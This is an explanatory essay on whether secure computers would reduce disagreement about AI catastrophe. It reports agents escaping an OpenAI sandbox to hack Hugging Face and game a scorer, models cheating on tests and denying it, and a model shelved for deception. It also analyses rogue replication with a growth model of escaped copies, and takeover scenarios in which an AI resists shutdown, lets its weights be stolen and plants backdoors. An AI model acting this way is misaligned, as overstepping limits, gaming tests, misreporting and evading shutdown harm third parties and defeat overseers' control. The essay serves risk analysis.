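Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the infrastructure behind its live service. The company did not know whose agents they were and notified law enforcement of the break-in. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that its own models were responsible and had broken in during a test of their hacking ability.

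In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access. It had relaxed the safeguards that make its public models refuse such work, because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the hacking, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some.

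The behavior had begun in May. OpenAI's technical report describes a training run in which an agent couldn't get a file it needed and left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server became a message board. They used login details that OpenAI had given them, so the message board itself required no hacking. By late May, agents had also exploited a flaw to reach the internet.

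OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed some of the activity in late May. On June 27 a security alert led staff to the agents, but the people on call said the test didn't need to stop. On July 5, after the agents had overloaded the server, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took the server offline, blocked the flaws they knew about and restarted testing on July 7. A day later the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

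Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator control of a research cluster by July 19, when another alert led the company to begin stopping the tests. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

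### What the agents were after

OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the main message board in under a week. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

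OpenAI first said the models broke in to get the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags days earlier.

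Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The published reasoning shows that some agents noted the attack was probably unauthorized and carried on, although early coverage by Fortune (2026) had suggested that the models may not have considered their actions cheating. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

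The incident is strong evidence that models can get out of a sandbox and into a real company's systems, since the agents found previously unknown flaws in software at both OpenAI and Hugging Face. It is much weaker evidence that a model would try to operate independently of its developer. The agents were pursuing a test score, and OpenAI's summary mentions no copy of a model's weights leaving the company. The agents sent commands to outside computers, but the models ran on OpenAI's machines, where the company could end the tests.

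Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that, in a separate case, OpenAI had paused an unreleased model that left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, acted against users' intentions or faked results. That total includes misbehavior that needs no hacking, so it doesn't show how often agents escape.

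### How much better security would have helped

The agents would have stayed in the sandbox if the software had not had the flaws they exploited. The sandbox had an opening because the agents needed to install software for their work, and they escaped through the server that provided it. If defenders could find and fix every serious flaw in such a server, a developer could give agents useful tools without also giving them a way out.

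But OpenAI had other ways to prevent the intrusion. It had a system that monitors models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a later experiment, ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls cut the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Neither measure depends much on whether cyber attackers or defenders have the advantage. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

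Hugging Face's response gives some reason for optimism about defense. Its AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and AI agents then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually take days. The company first tried commercial models for the analysis, but their safeguards blocked requests containing real attack code, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Defenders may therefore lose time even when they have the better technology, because they can't use it when they need it.

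### METR's analysis of AI spreading on its own

METR uses the term "rogue replication" for AI systems that can evade attempts to shut them down, and can acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans. It treats this as one of two main precursors to an AI takeover. The other is AI that speeds up AI research more than tenfold. The 2023 forecasters expected evidence of abilities similar to rogue replication to narrow their disagreement most.

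When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it judged rogue replication very unlikely within six months if AI kept improving at its usual pace. It based this partly on the length of the software tasks that models could complete. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max succeeded half the time on tasks that take a human expert about 2 hours and 40 minutes, and METR's pessimistic projection was that this length would reach about 13 hours by April 2026. METR thought an AI would need to be far more reliable than that to survive outside its developer's control while police and fraud investigators tried to catch it. Agents that could do hour-long programming tasks had also made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine.

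By mid-2026 METR was more worried. It had examined whether the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small one. It also concludes that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one of any size running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. It also found that agents were noticeably weaker at stealth, strategic judgment and predicting what an adversary would do.

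The July incident fits that assessment fairly well. When OpenAI's staff treated the problem as a faulty test and closed individual gaps, the agents got around the fixes almost immediately. Once the company understood that the problem was more serious, it could stop the test runs and lock away the research model's weights. The incident also shows that being able to shut agents down helps little until somebody decides to do it.

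METR's reassurance about shutdown applies to agents on an AI company's own computers. If copies spread to machines with many owners, there is no "single off switch" (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no organization would have the authority to enforce a shutdown everywhere. *The Closing Window* (2026), which draws on METR's earlier work, expects that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous AI of this kind could be extraordinarily difficult. It cites a RAND study of extreme measures, such as disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions or trying to shut down the global internet.

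Governments would also need to find out who or what was behind an attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and reports that identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. Hugging Face had the same problem in July, when it had contained the intrusion but couldn't tell which model was responsible.

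### Where an escaped AI could live

Strong cyber defense would leave an escaped AI with fewer computers it could run on. To escape, it would first have to move its weights off its developer's servers, and limits on outgoing data could slow it down as they would a human thief. It would then need advanced AI chips, which few ordinary office computers have. Those chips are mostly in data centers, whose owners have good reason to watch for unauthorized use.

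An example with invented numbers shows why the balance matters so much here. Suppose 100 copies of an AI have escaped, and defenders find and shut down 30% of all copies each month. Over the same month, each copy sets up an average of 0.35 new copies on hacked machines and 0.15 on machines it rents. The population then grows by 20% a month:

monthly growth = new copies on hacked machines + new copies on rented machines − copies shut down = 0.35 + 0.15 − 0.30 = 0.20

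| New copies on hacked machines, per copy each month | New copies on rented machines, per copy each month | Copies after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.15 | about 890 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.15 | about 14 |
| 0 | 0.35 | about 180 |

Cutting new copies on hacked machines from 0.35 to 0.15 is enough to stop the population from growing, and a larger cut makes it shrink, so defenders don't have to stop every break-in. A moderate shift in the balance between offense and defense could therefore determine whether an escaped AI spreads or dies out.

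The last row shows the limit of this argument. If the AI can rent enough computers, it keeps spreading even when it can't hack any. Renting takes money, and hacking is one way to get it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that an escaped AI could copy North Korea, which has stolen billions of dollars through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. Better security would reduce that income, but an AI might also earn money by freelancing under a false identity or scamming people. Preventing that would depend on banks and cloud companies checking who their customers are.

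Some AIs would not have to escape from a laboratory, because someone could download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and tell it to survive and spread. Perfect security at AI companies would not prevent that, but secure computers elsewhere would still limit how far the model spread.

### AI that has no need to break in

An AI that a company already trusts may be able to do harm without escaping the company's systems. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and an agent with permission to change a company's software could abuse that permission as a dishonest employee might. Even defenses that keep out every outside intruder would not prevent this. Companies can limit what each agent may do and require a second approval for important changes, but these controls only work if someone maintains them and monitors the alerts. METR warned in 2025 that sabotage inside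 AI companies might contribute to a takeover even if models couldn't replicate on their own.

This exception is serious, but it concerns AI that stays where it is. An AI that has to escape and keep running must get past other people's computer security at almost every step. Other pathways to catastrophe depend less on hacking. A government that wants a model's weights can bribe an employee instead, and the death toll from an attack on a power grid depends heavily on food, fuel and repair crews. An escaping AI has fewer alternatives to hacking, so escape is the pathway most sensitive to the balance between cyber offense and defense.

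An AI could escape without causing a catastrophe. A few hundred copies that paid for their servers with stolen money would be an expensive crime problem, but people might live with it for years, as they do with ransomware gangs. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that releasing even one powerful AI could mean losing control for good, but its scenario requires that AI to subdue human resistance. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI a 30% chance of escaping and surviving if offense is favored and a 3% chance if defense is, and gives a surviving AI a 5% chance of gaining lasting power over humanity. The risk of catastrophe through escape would be 1.5% if offense is favored and 0.15% if defense is. A forecaster who accepted the same chances of escape but put the last step at 90% would get 27% and 2.7%. Two people could therefore agree about computer security and still disagree widely about how much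 it matters.

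## Takeover by a misaligned AI and whether it needs hacking

A misaligned AI could gain the control it needs for a takeover by breaking into systems, or people could give it that control willingly. Better computer security would make break-ins harder but would do little to stop people from handing over control.

| Route to takeover | Role of hacking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seizing computers and weapons | Needs it | The owners are trying to keep the AI out |
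| Biological attack | Helped by it | Hacking could open laboratories or disable disease monitoring, but the AI might already run a laboratory or pay people who do |
| Persuading leaders | Helped by it | Stolen secrets are useful for blackmail, but good arguments require no break-in |
| Being handed authority | Independent of it | Companies, governments and armies give the AI access themselves |
| Gradual replacement of people in the economy and the state | Independent of it | People lose influence because AI does their work better or more cheaply |

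These routes overlap. An AI that already commands a country's drones doesn't have to hack them, so even seizing weapons requires hacking only where people haven't given the AI control of them.

### A takeover that starts with trust

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the AI race continues and AI takes over. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, automates its own AI research, and by September 2027 its model Agent-4 is better at that research than any human. Agent-4's training mostly rewarded success at tasks, and only a small part aimed at honesty. The model ends up with goals of its own, such as continuing its research and avoiding shutdown. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs of this but no proof. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using the model,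 largely because a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

Agent-4 never tries to escape from its data center, because it gains more by staying. As long as it appears aligned, OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, including the company's cybersecurity and the design of its successor, Agent-5. Agent-4 secretly designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins over officials with excellent advice, and the American military gives it access to weapons because it fears what China's AI is building.

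In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace deal in which a new AI, Consensus-1, replaces them both. People believe it will serve both countries, but the two AIs have designed it to serve themselves. By then robots are filling whole regions with factories. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

In AI 2027, Agent-5 uses ordinary lobbying and office politics, and Kokotajlo et al. think the story would work even if Agent-5 were no better at these than a typical corporate lobbyist. The scenario's list of takeaways mentions hacking only as one of several superhuman abilities, along with strategy and weapons development.

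Hacking matters more to the race before the takeover. China has stolen the weights of an earlier model, Agent-2, and the theft helps DeepCent stay close to OpenBrain. If OpenBrain had kept those weights safe, DeepCent would presumably have been further behind, and the committee might have agreed to pause. Two changed votes would have reversed its decision. Strong cyber defense could therefore have prevented this takeover by easing the race, even though the AIs gained power almost entirely through access people had given them.

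### Buterin's case for the defenders

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI in the scenario becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defenses stay roughly where they are. He points out that the same scenario has AI curing aging by 2029, and argues that if the best AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-best should be able to help defenders a great deal. He therefore considers the biological, hacking and persuasion routes each "far from a slam-dunk".

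Buterin thinks that better air filtering, disease detection and immunity could keep a biological attack from killing nearly everyone, but only under three conditions:

- Local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control are in charge of physical security.
- The leading AI can't hack everyone's defenses and switch them off at once.
- It doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

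Even in this optimistic account, then, secure computers are necessary but not sufficient.

Buterin expects defenders to end up with a large advantage over hackers, once software developers have tools as good as the attackers' and can find flaws before they release a program. Buterin expects some flaws to survive where people can't specify exactly what they want from the software, or where they care more about new features than security, but thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive. That seems too confident for a hospital or a power grid, which has many users and functions, and whose staff can lose their passwords or take bribes.

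Buterin also argues that if the scenario's 100 million superintelligent copies, each thinking 2,400 times as fast as a human, can't write code without such flaws, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes. The model Claude Mythos later found flaws in real software quickly, but Buterin remained optimistic. In a May 2026 post reported by Bankless (2026), he argued that AI will make formal verification (machine-checked proof that software has a stated property) one of the most important tools in cybersecurity.

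To help people resist persuasion, Buterin wants them to have AI on their own devices that is loyal to them and checks what others tell them. If the decisive events happen within a few years, it might be enough for politicians, civil servants and certain programmers to have it by then.

AI can already persuade people better than human experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and humans try to change strangers' opinions on British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, who could choose the questions and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to give real money to charity.

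The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against it. This somewhat supports Buterin's proposal, since a second AI could supply opposing facts just as fast. The experiment is weaker evidence about takeover, because a general deciding whether to give an AI control of weapons has far more reason to be careful than someone in a 14-minute chat.

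### Who would build the defenses

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, which reposts the essay with comments, Kokotajlo (2025) agrees that a friendly AI of similar power could prepare for any particular attack, and that a real takeover would probably be messier than the fictional one. But nobody in the scenario has such an AI. OpenBrain's and DeepCent's AIs are both misaligned, and Kokotajlo imagines that the two companies have absorbed or crushed most of their competitors. The world would therefore rely on misaligned AIs to build its defenses, and they could withhold or sabotage the ones that mattered.

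Securing computers at that stage would also be too late. Kokotajlo notes that even if France's power grid could withstand superintelligent hacking, France would still have to defeat an army of robots and drones made in America and China.

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski doubts that hundreds of AI companies would help, because they would all train their models with similar methods and data. Demski also argues that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any plan a human can name, so showing that particular plans might fail proves little. This is a fair warning against treating a list of routes as complete, but an AI can only find a better plan if one exists. A chess master will find moves that a beginner can't foresee, but can still lose after giving away enough pieces. Kokotajlo answers that an AI trusted by its company and the government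 would have the stronger position as well as the greater skill. Another reader suspects that such arguments about methods are really about how much smarter than humans the AI will be.

An example with invented numbers shows why it matters so much whether defenders have a trustworthy AI. Suppose a misaligned AI tries hacking, persuasion and a biological attack, and success in any one of them is enough for takeover. Each has an independent 10% chance of success if defenders have a trustworthy AI of similar power, and an 80% chance if they don't. The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, with the trustworthy AI and 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, without it.

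| Chance of takeover | All three routes open | Hacking impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have a trustworthy AI of similar power | 27% | 19% |
| Defenders don't have one | 99% | 96% |

Making hacking impossible lowers the chance by 8 points in the top row and 3 in the bottom row, while a trustworthy AI lowers it by more than 70 points in either column. The example probably understates the value of secure computers, because they would also protect disease monitoring and other defenses. It also assumes the AI is willing to try everything. Buterin thinks a high chance of even partial failure might deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose.

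### Whether people would notice sabotage

Tom Davidson, replying to Kokotajlo, doubts that an AI could hold back defenses without being detected. OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for 50 of their own. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage. The company could then train the AI to stop holding back, which might also remove some of its misalignment.

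Kokotajlo answers with a comparison to OpenAI. Outside experts could list the ten best things the company could do to prevent concentration of power, and it might be doing none of them. People wouldn't take this as proof of bad intentions, because they disagree about what the company should do. A misaligned AI could likewise run many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

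In the same discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden objects that a company has more power over its own AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. He argues that if everyone at the company distrusted the AI and wanted the defenses, their pressure could have a substantial effect. Kokotajlo accepts this but expects the company's leaders to trust their AI by then. Davidson also thinks it unlikely that a company would make so much effort.

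Comparing lists works only if people can recognize a good defense. Cyber defense may be easier to accept from an untrusted AI than other kinds, because a simple program can check a mathematical proof about software no matter who wrote the proof. Thane Ruthenis, in a side discussion about making deals with AIs, doubts that even this would be safe, because a superintelligence might exploit a bug in the checking program or prove something subtly different from what people thought they had asked for. People could perhaps get secure software from a less capable AI and still have no reliable way to check its advice on biology or war.

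### How long the leader stays ahead

Kokotajlo fears that defenders would lose if their AI were six months behind. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader while AI was rapidly improving itself. At least one of those companies would also need an aligned AI, and he expects the extra work of aligning its AI to set a company back by more than three months. Davidson thinks a six-month lag would be fine because building physical defenses and taking over the world would both take years.

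Part of this disagreement is about what the leader can do with the time. At one point in AI 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in AI methods every week. At that rate, a six-month lead equals about 26 years of research, but nobody could build 26 years' worth of factories in six months. A short lead therefore helps most with routes to takeover that need only software, such as hacking. In six months, an AI might get into nearly every network but still be years away from having a robot army.

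The best open-weight model is already close to Kokotajlo's three-month limit in general ability, but the gap could widen quickly if the leading laboratory's AI began to speed up its research.

Having several strong AIs would help only if they didn't join forces against people. Finnveden expects misaligned AIs to be able to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson thinks one of them might instead expose the others in return for a deal with humans, who can use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. Finnveden likes the idea of such deals but doubts people would offer enough.

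### An AI that has lost people's trust

The AI Futures Project followed AI 2027 with *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, which describes a closer race in which hacking matters much more. OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind, and one of them develops an aligned AI called Elara-3. After testing suggests that Agent-4 is misaligned, the American government orders OpenBrain to shut it down.

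Agent-4 has prepared for this by using its role in OpenBrain's security to let Chinese hackers steal its weights. It then copies itself from China to cryptocurrency-mining farms and cloud data centers, publishes its weights, and offers help to governments that fear American dominance. More than a dozen countries start using it. Many let it direct drones and missiles. In countries that refuse, it hides backdoors in whatever military software it can break into.

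Even so, Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of takeover at only 10%, and they never get into any country's nuclear command system. They settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of outer space and leaves Earth to Elara-3 and humanity.

Strong cyber defense would have changed this story considerably. Agent-4 couldn't have planted backdoors in the weapons of countries that refused its help, and it would have had fewer computers to hide on. But better software would not have prevented the original theft, because the AI guarding the weights let the thieves in. It also would not have stopped governments from giving Agent-4 their missiles. In its commentary, AI Futures Project expects a misaligned AI to concentrate on whichever critical field most favors attackers.

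Agent-4 has almost no use for hacking unless people distrust it, in which case hacking helps it a great deal. The balance between cyber offense and defense therefore matters most to someone who expects people to discover that an AI is misaligned before giving it much power.

### Losing control without an attack

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose control even if no AI ever planned to take it. Economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do nearly all of this work, that need disappears.

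Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that lets AI decide. As wages shrink, people have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what people want. A government that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, as is true today of some governments that depend on oil revenue. Human soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces wouldn't need their consent.

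People could try to use one institution to protect themselves from another, for example by passing laws to preserve jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence those laws and public opinion. In the worst case, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. Making each AI do what its owner intends would not be enough to prevent this, because the owners are under the same competitive pressure.

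A gradual handover of control to AI could be as permanent as a takeover by a misaligned AI. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and notes that no single agent or event causes it, so a security team would have no intruder to detect. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) considers such a handover especially likely in competitive fields like the military, where commanders may fear falling behind less hesitant rivals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long pause would give people time to change course while they still had influence.

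Secure computers could even speed up the handover, because a general is more likely to put an AI in charge of drones if nobody can hack the drones. Frequent break-ins would give organizations a reason to keep people and manual controls, but could also push organizations to hand their security to AI. OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its network partly because the company fears Chinese hackers. In the follow-up scenario, Agent-4 secretly strengthens criminal gangs so that governments will want its help with policing and cyber defense.

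### The routes that strong cyber defense leaves open

If defense wins, an AI can't seize laboratories, power grids or command systems from people determined to keep it out. That should considerably lower the estimates of people who expect a takeover to begin with an escape or a sudden attack. It should lower estimates much less among people who expect something like AI 2027, in which the AI already has authorized access to the systems that matter. If offense wins, estimates should rise most among people who had counted on giving AI very little authority, because an AI could use hacking to gain the authority they had withheld.

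To win, defenders would probably also depend on AI that watches networks and repairs software, and a misaligned AI in that role would already have deep access to the systems it protects. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, his colleague Eli Lifland suggests that learning to test an AI's alignment by 2028 may matter more than being able to build an aligned AI of human ability by then.

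## The difficulty of alignment

It is hard to test whether an AI is aligned because a developer can see what a model does but has to infer why. During training, the developer rewards some answers and actions, which makes similar ones more likely. Two models with different goals earn the same rewards as long as they behave the same way. For example, a model that aims to write correct software and one that aims to please its graders will write the same programs if the graders can spot every mistake. They have reason to act differently only when the graders could miss a mistake.

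The difficulty of alignment doesn't depend on whether anyone can break into the developer's network. Even if every computer were secure, the same training would produce a model with the same goals. Proof that cyber defenders will win would show that malicious people could do less with AI, but not what goals a model had learned.

The one direct exception is sabotage. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, note that misuse can lead to misalignment by corrupting the training process, and an intruder in a laboratory's network might do that. Strong defenses would keep the intruder out. But the pessimists' argument doesn't depend on sabotage, because they expect ordinary training to go wrong by itself.

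### Passing tests for the wrong reasons

Grey and Segerie describe two ways alignment could fail. In specification gaming, a model satisfies the literal instructions but not the intention behind them. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they broke into Hugging Face in pursuit of a test score. In a treacherous turn, a model appears aligned throughout training and shows different priorities only once it is powerful enough to act on them. Such a model would pass its tests because it would have to behave well in them to be released.

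Tests are also becoming less informative. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in tests, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere if the model recognizes the test, though recognizing it doesn't necessarily mean the model is misaligned.

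Two people can therefore see the same result and draw different conclusions. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist both think there is an even chance that a new model is misaligned, and both expect an aligned model to pass its tests 95% of the time. The optimist thinks a misaligned model would pass 10% of the time, and the pessimist thinks 90%. If the model passes, the optimist's estimate that it is misaligned falls to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95), or about 10%. The pessimist's estimate falls only to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95), or about 49%. More tests of the same kind would do little to bring the estimates closer, because a model that could recognize one as a test could probably recognize the rest.

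### Finding faults and fixing them

Optimists point out that present models mostly do what people ask, and that developers find and correct many of the exceptions. Kraus made the same point when arguing against the comparison between training and evolution. Herd, who is pessimistic about what people will do with obedient AIs, still expects developers to learn to make AI follow orders. OpenAI's experiment after the Hugging Face intrusion also supports the optimists, since ChatGPT's standard instructions and controls made the model far less likely to compromise infrastructure.

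Developers can also use several layers of protection instead of relying on a single test. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes how the company keeps models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and adds protections against misuse and misalignment when customers get access. An optimist can accept that every layer is imperfect and still think a dangerous fault is unlikely to get through all of them.

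A pessimist would answer that the layers may fail together. If a model has learned to behave well whenever someone might be watching, it could pass the alignment tests and show no bad behavior for the monitors to detect. The two sides also disagree about whether experience with today's models will apply to later ones. Optimists think correcting faults in each model helps prepare people for the next, while pessimists think the methods may stop working once a model understands them better than the people using them do.

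### The model OpenAI held back

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), the company had intended to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, but researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what it was authorized to do and one of how it reported its own actions.

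Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that a model whose release OpenAI delayed showed what the company considered high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model would also go beyond a request without checking back for directions. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) adds that it had become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also lead the agent to look for a way around a restriction when it should stop and ask.

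An optimist would say the process worked as it should, because OpenAI's tests found a fault before customers had the model and the company cancelled a planned release because of it. A pessimist would point out that a newer model behaved worse than an older one, and that the tests could catch only deception the model failed to hide. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That release is consistent with the company having corrected the fault, but also with it having trained the model to do better on those particular tests.

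British tests have produced similarly ambiguous evidence. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI examined cheated on hacking tasks and that most denied it when asked. AISI says one model, faced with a task that a setup error had made impossible, tried to get into the institute's testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, in some respects faster than the institute had expected, so testers may not always catch such attempts before they do damage.

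### How security could allow more attempts

Secure computers can't improve a model's goals, but they could prevent a misaligned model from escaping and causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity could learn from the failed escape if somebody noticed it, whereas Grey and Segerie observe that it can't learn from an existential catastrophe.

OpenAI has already used failures in this way. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced more secure research environments, wider monitoring of models' written reasoning and more alignment research. The company's reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking. In September it disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorization. NPR reports that OpenAI then paused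 training of its most advanced models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It could pause them because they were still on computers it controlled.

A simple model shows how much such second chances might be worth. Let s be the chance that one attempt at alignment succeeds, and k the chance that, after a failure, developers notice the problem and contain the AI before it does irreversible harm. They then try again, as many times as necessary. If the chances stay the same each time:

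chance of eventual success = s ÷ [1 − (1 − s) × k]

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Eventual success if developers catch 50% of failures | Eventual success if they catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 10% | 18% | 53% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Catching more failures changes the forecast most for people in the middle rows. Someone who gives each attempt a 1% chance of success still expects humanity to fail 91% of the time, and someone who gives it a 90% chance already considered failure unlikely. Better containment would therefore do least to bring the most confident pessimists and optimists together. In reality, the chance of success would change from one attempt to the next. Developers might learn from each failure, but the next model might be more capable and harder to align.

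Better security can raise k only so far, because developers have to notice a failure before they can respond to it. If they recognize only half of their misaligned models, even perfect containment leaves them in the 50% column, because they will trust the other models and eventually release them from containment. Developers also have to be willing to stop. In AI 2027, a rival is close behind OpenBrain, so OpenBrain keeps using a model it has reason to suspect.

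### Defenders who rely on AI

On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability on the company's own scale. With the right tools and access, such a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Defenders will probably need AI of similar ability to find those flaws first, and they will have to show it their code, alerts and perhaps passwords.

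A misaligned AI in that position could report 99 flaws and keep quiet about one. The two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on measure what a defender would need from it. An AI that exceeds its authority might shut down a hospital's network while trying to protect it, and an AI that misreports its work might leave open a hole that the staff believe it has closed. OpenAI markets its defensive tools with this in mind, and its *Safety* news page lists GPT-6 Cyber, a November product, as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents".

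If cyber defense depends on AI, people may have to settle part of the argument about alignment before an answer about hacking can settle much of the argument about catastrophe. Suppose two people agree that defenders have a 90% chance of holding out if their AI is trustworthy and a 20% chance if it isn't. If one thinks the AI is 90% likely to be trustworthy and the other thinks 20%, they will put the defenders' overall chances at 83% and 34%.

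- The first person's chance that defense wins is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.2), or 83%.
- The second person's is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2), or 34%.

They have no technical disagreement about computer security. The whole 49-point gap comes from their views on alignment, so evidence about software flaws alone can't close it.

With the same numbers, a successful defense would also be evidence that the AI was aligned. If both people learned that the defense had succeeded, the second would raise the probability that the AI was trustworthy from 20% to 53% (0.18 ÷ 0.34). This could narrow their disagreement considerably, but only about the AI that did the defending. A pessimist who expects the trouble to start with much more capable systems could accept that this one was trustworthy and still worry about its successors.

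Some cyber defenses, such as machine-checked proofs and limits on outgoing data, work the same whatever the AI's goals are. The more a defender can rely on these measures, the less the balance between cyber offense and defense depends on alignment. These measures are least useful for work that requires judgment, such as deciding whether an employee's odd behavior at midnight is an attack.

### The dispute if defense wins

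Someone can be hopeful about cyber defense and still worry about controlling AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, write that AI is already strengthening America's ability to defend against cyber threats, but they also want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Secure networks wouldn't remove the reason for such a limit, because a superintelligence could still gain power from people who trusted it.

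Even if everyone knew that cyber defense would beat offense, people would still disagree about alignment. Pessimists would say that developers can't tell a well-aligned model from one that has learned to look aligned, while optimists would say that developers can correct faults as they appear. This disagreement would matter little to some optimists, who, like the skeptical forecasters of 2023, doubt that AI could kill everyone, whatever its goals.

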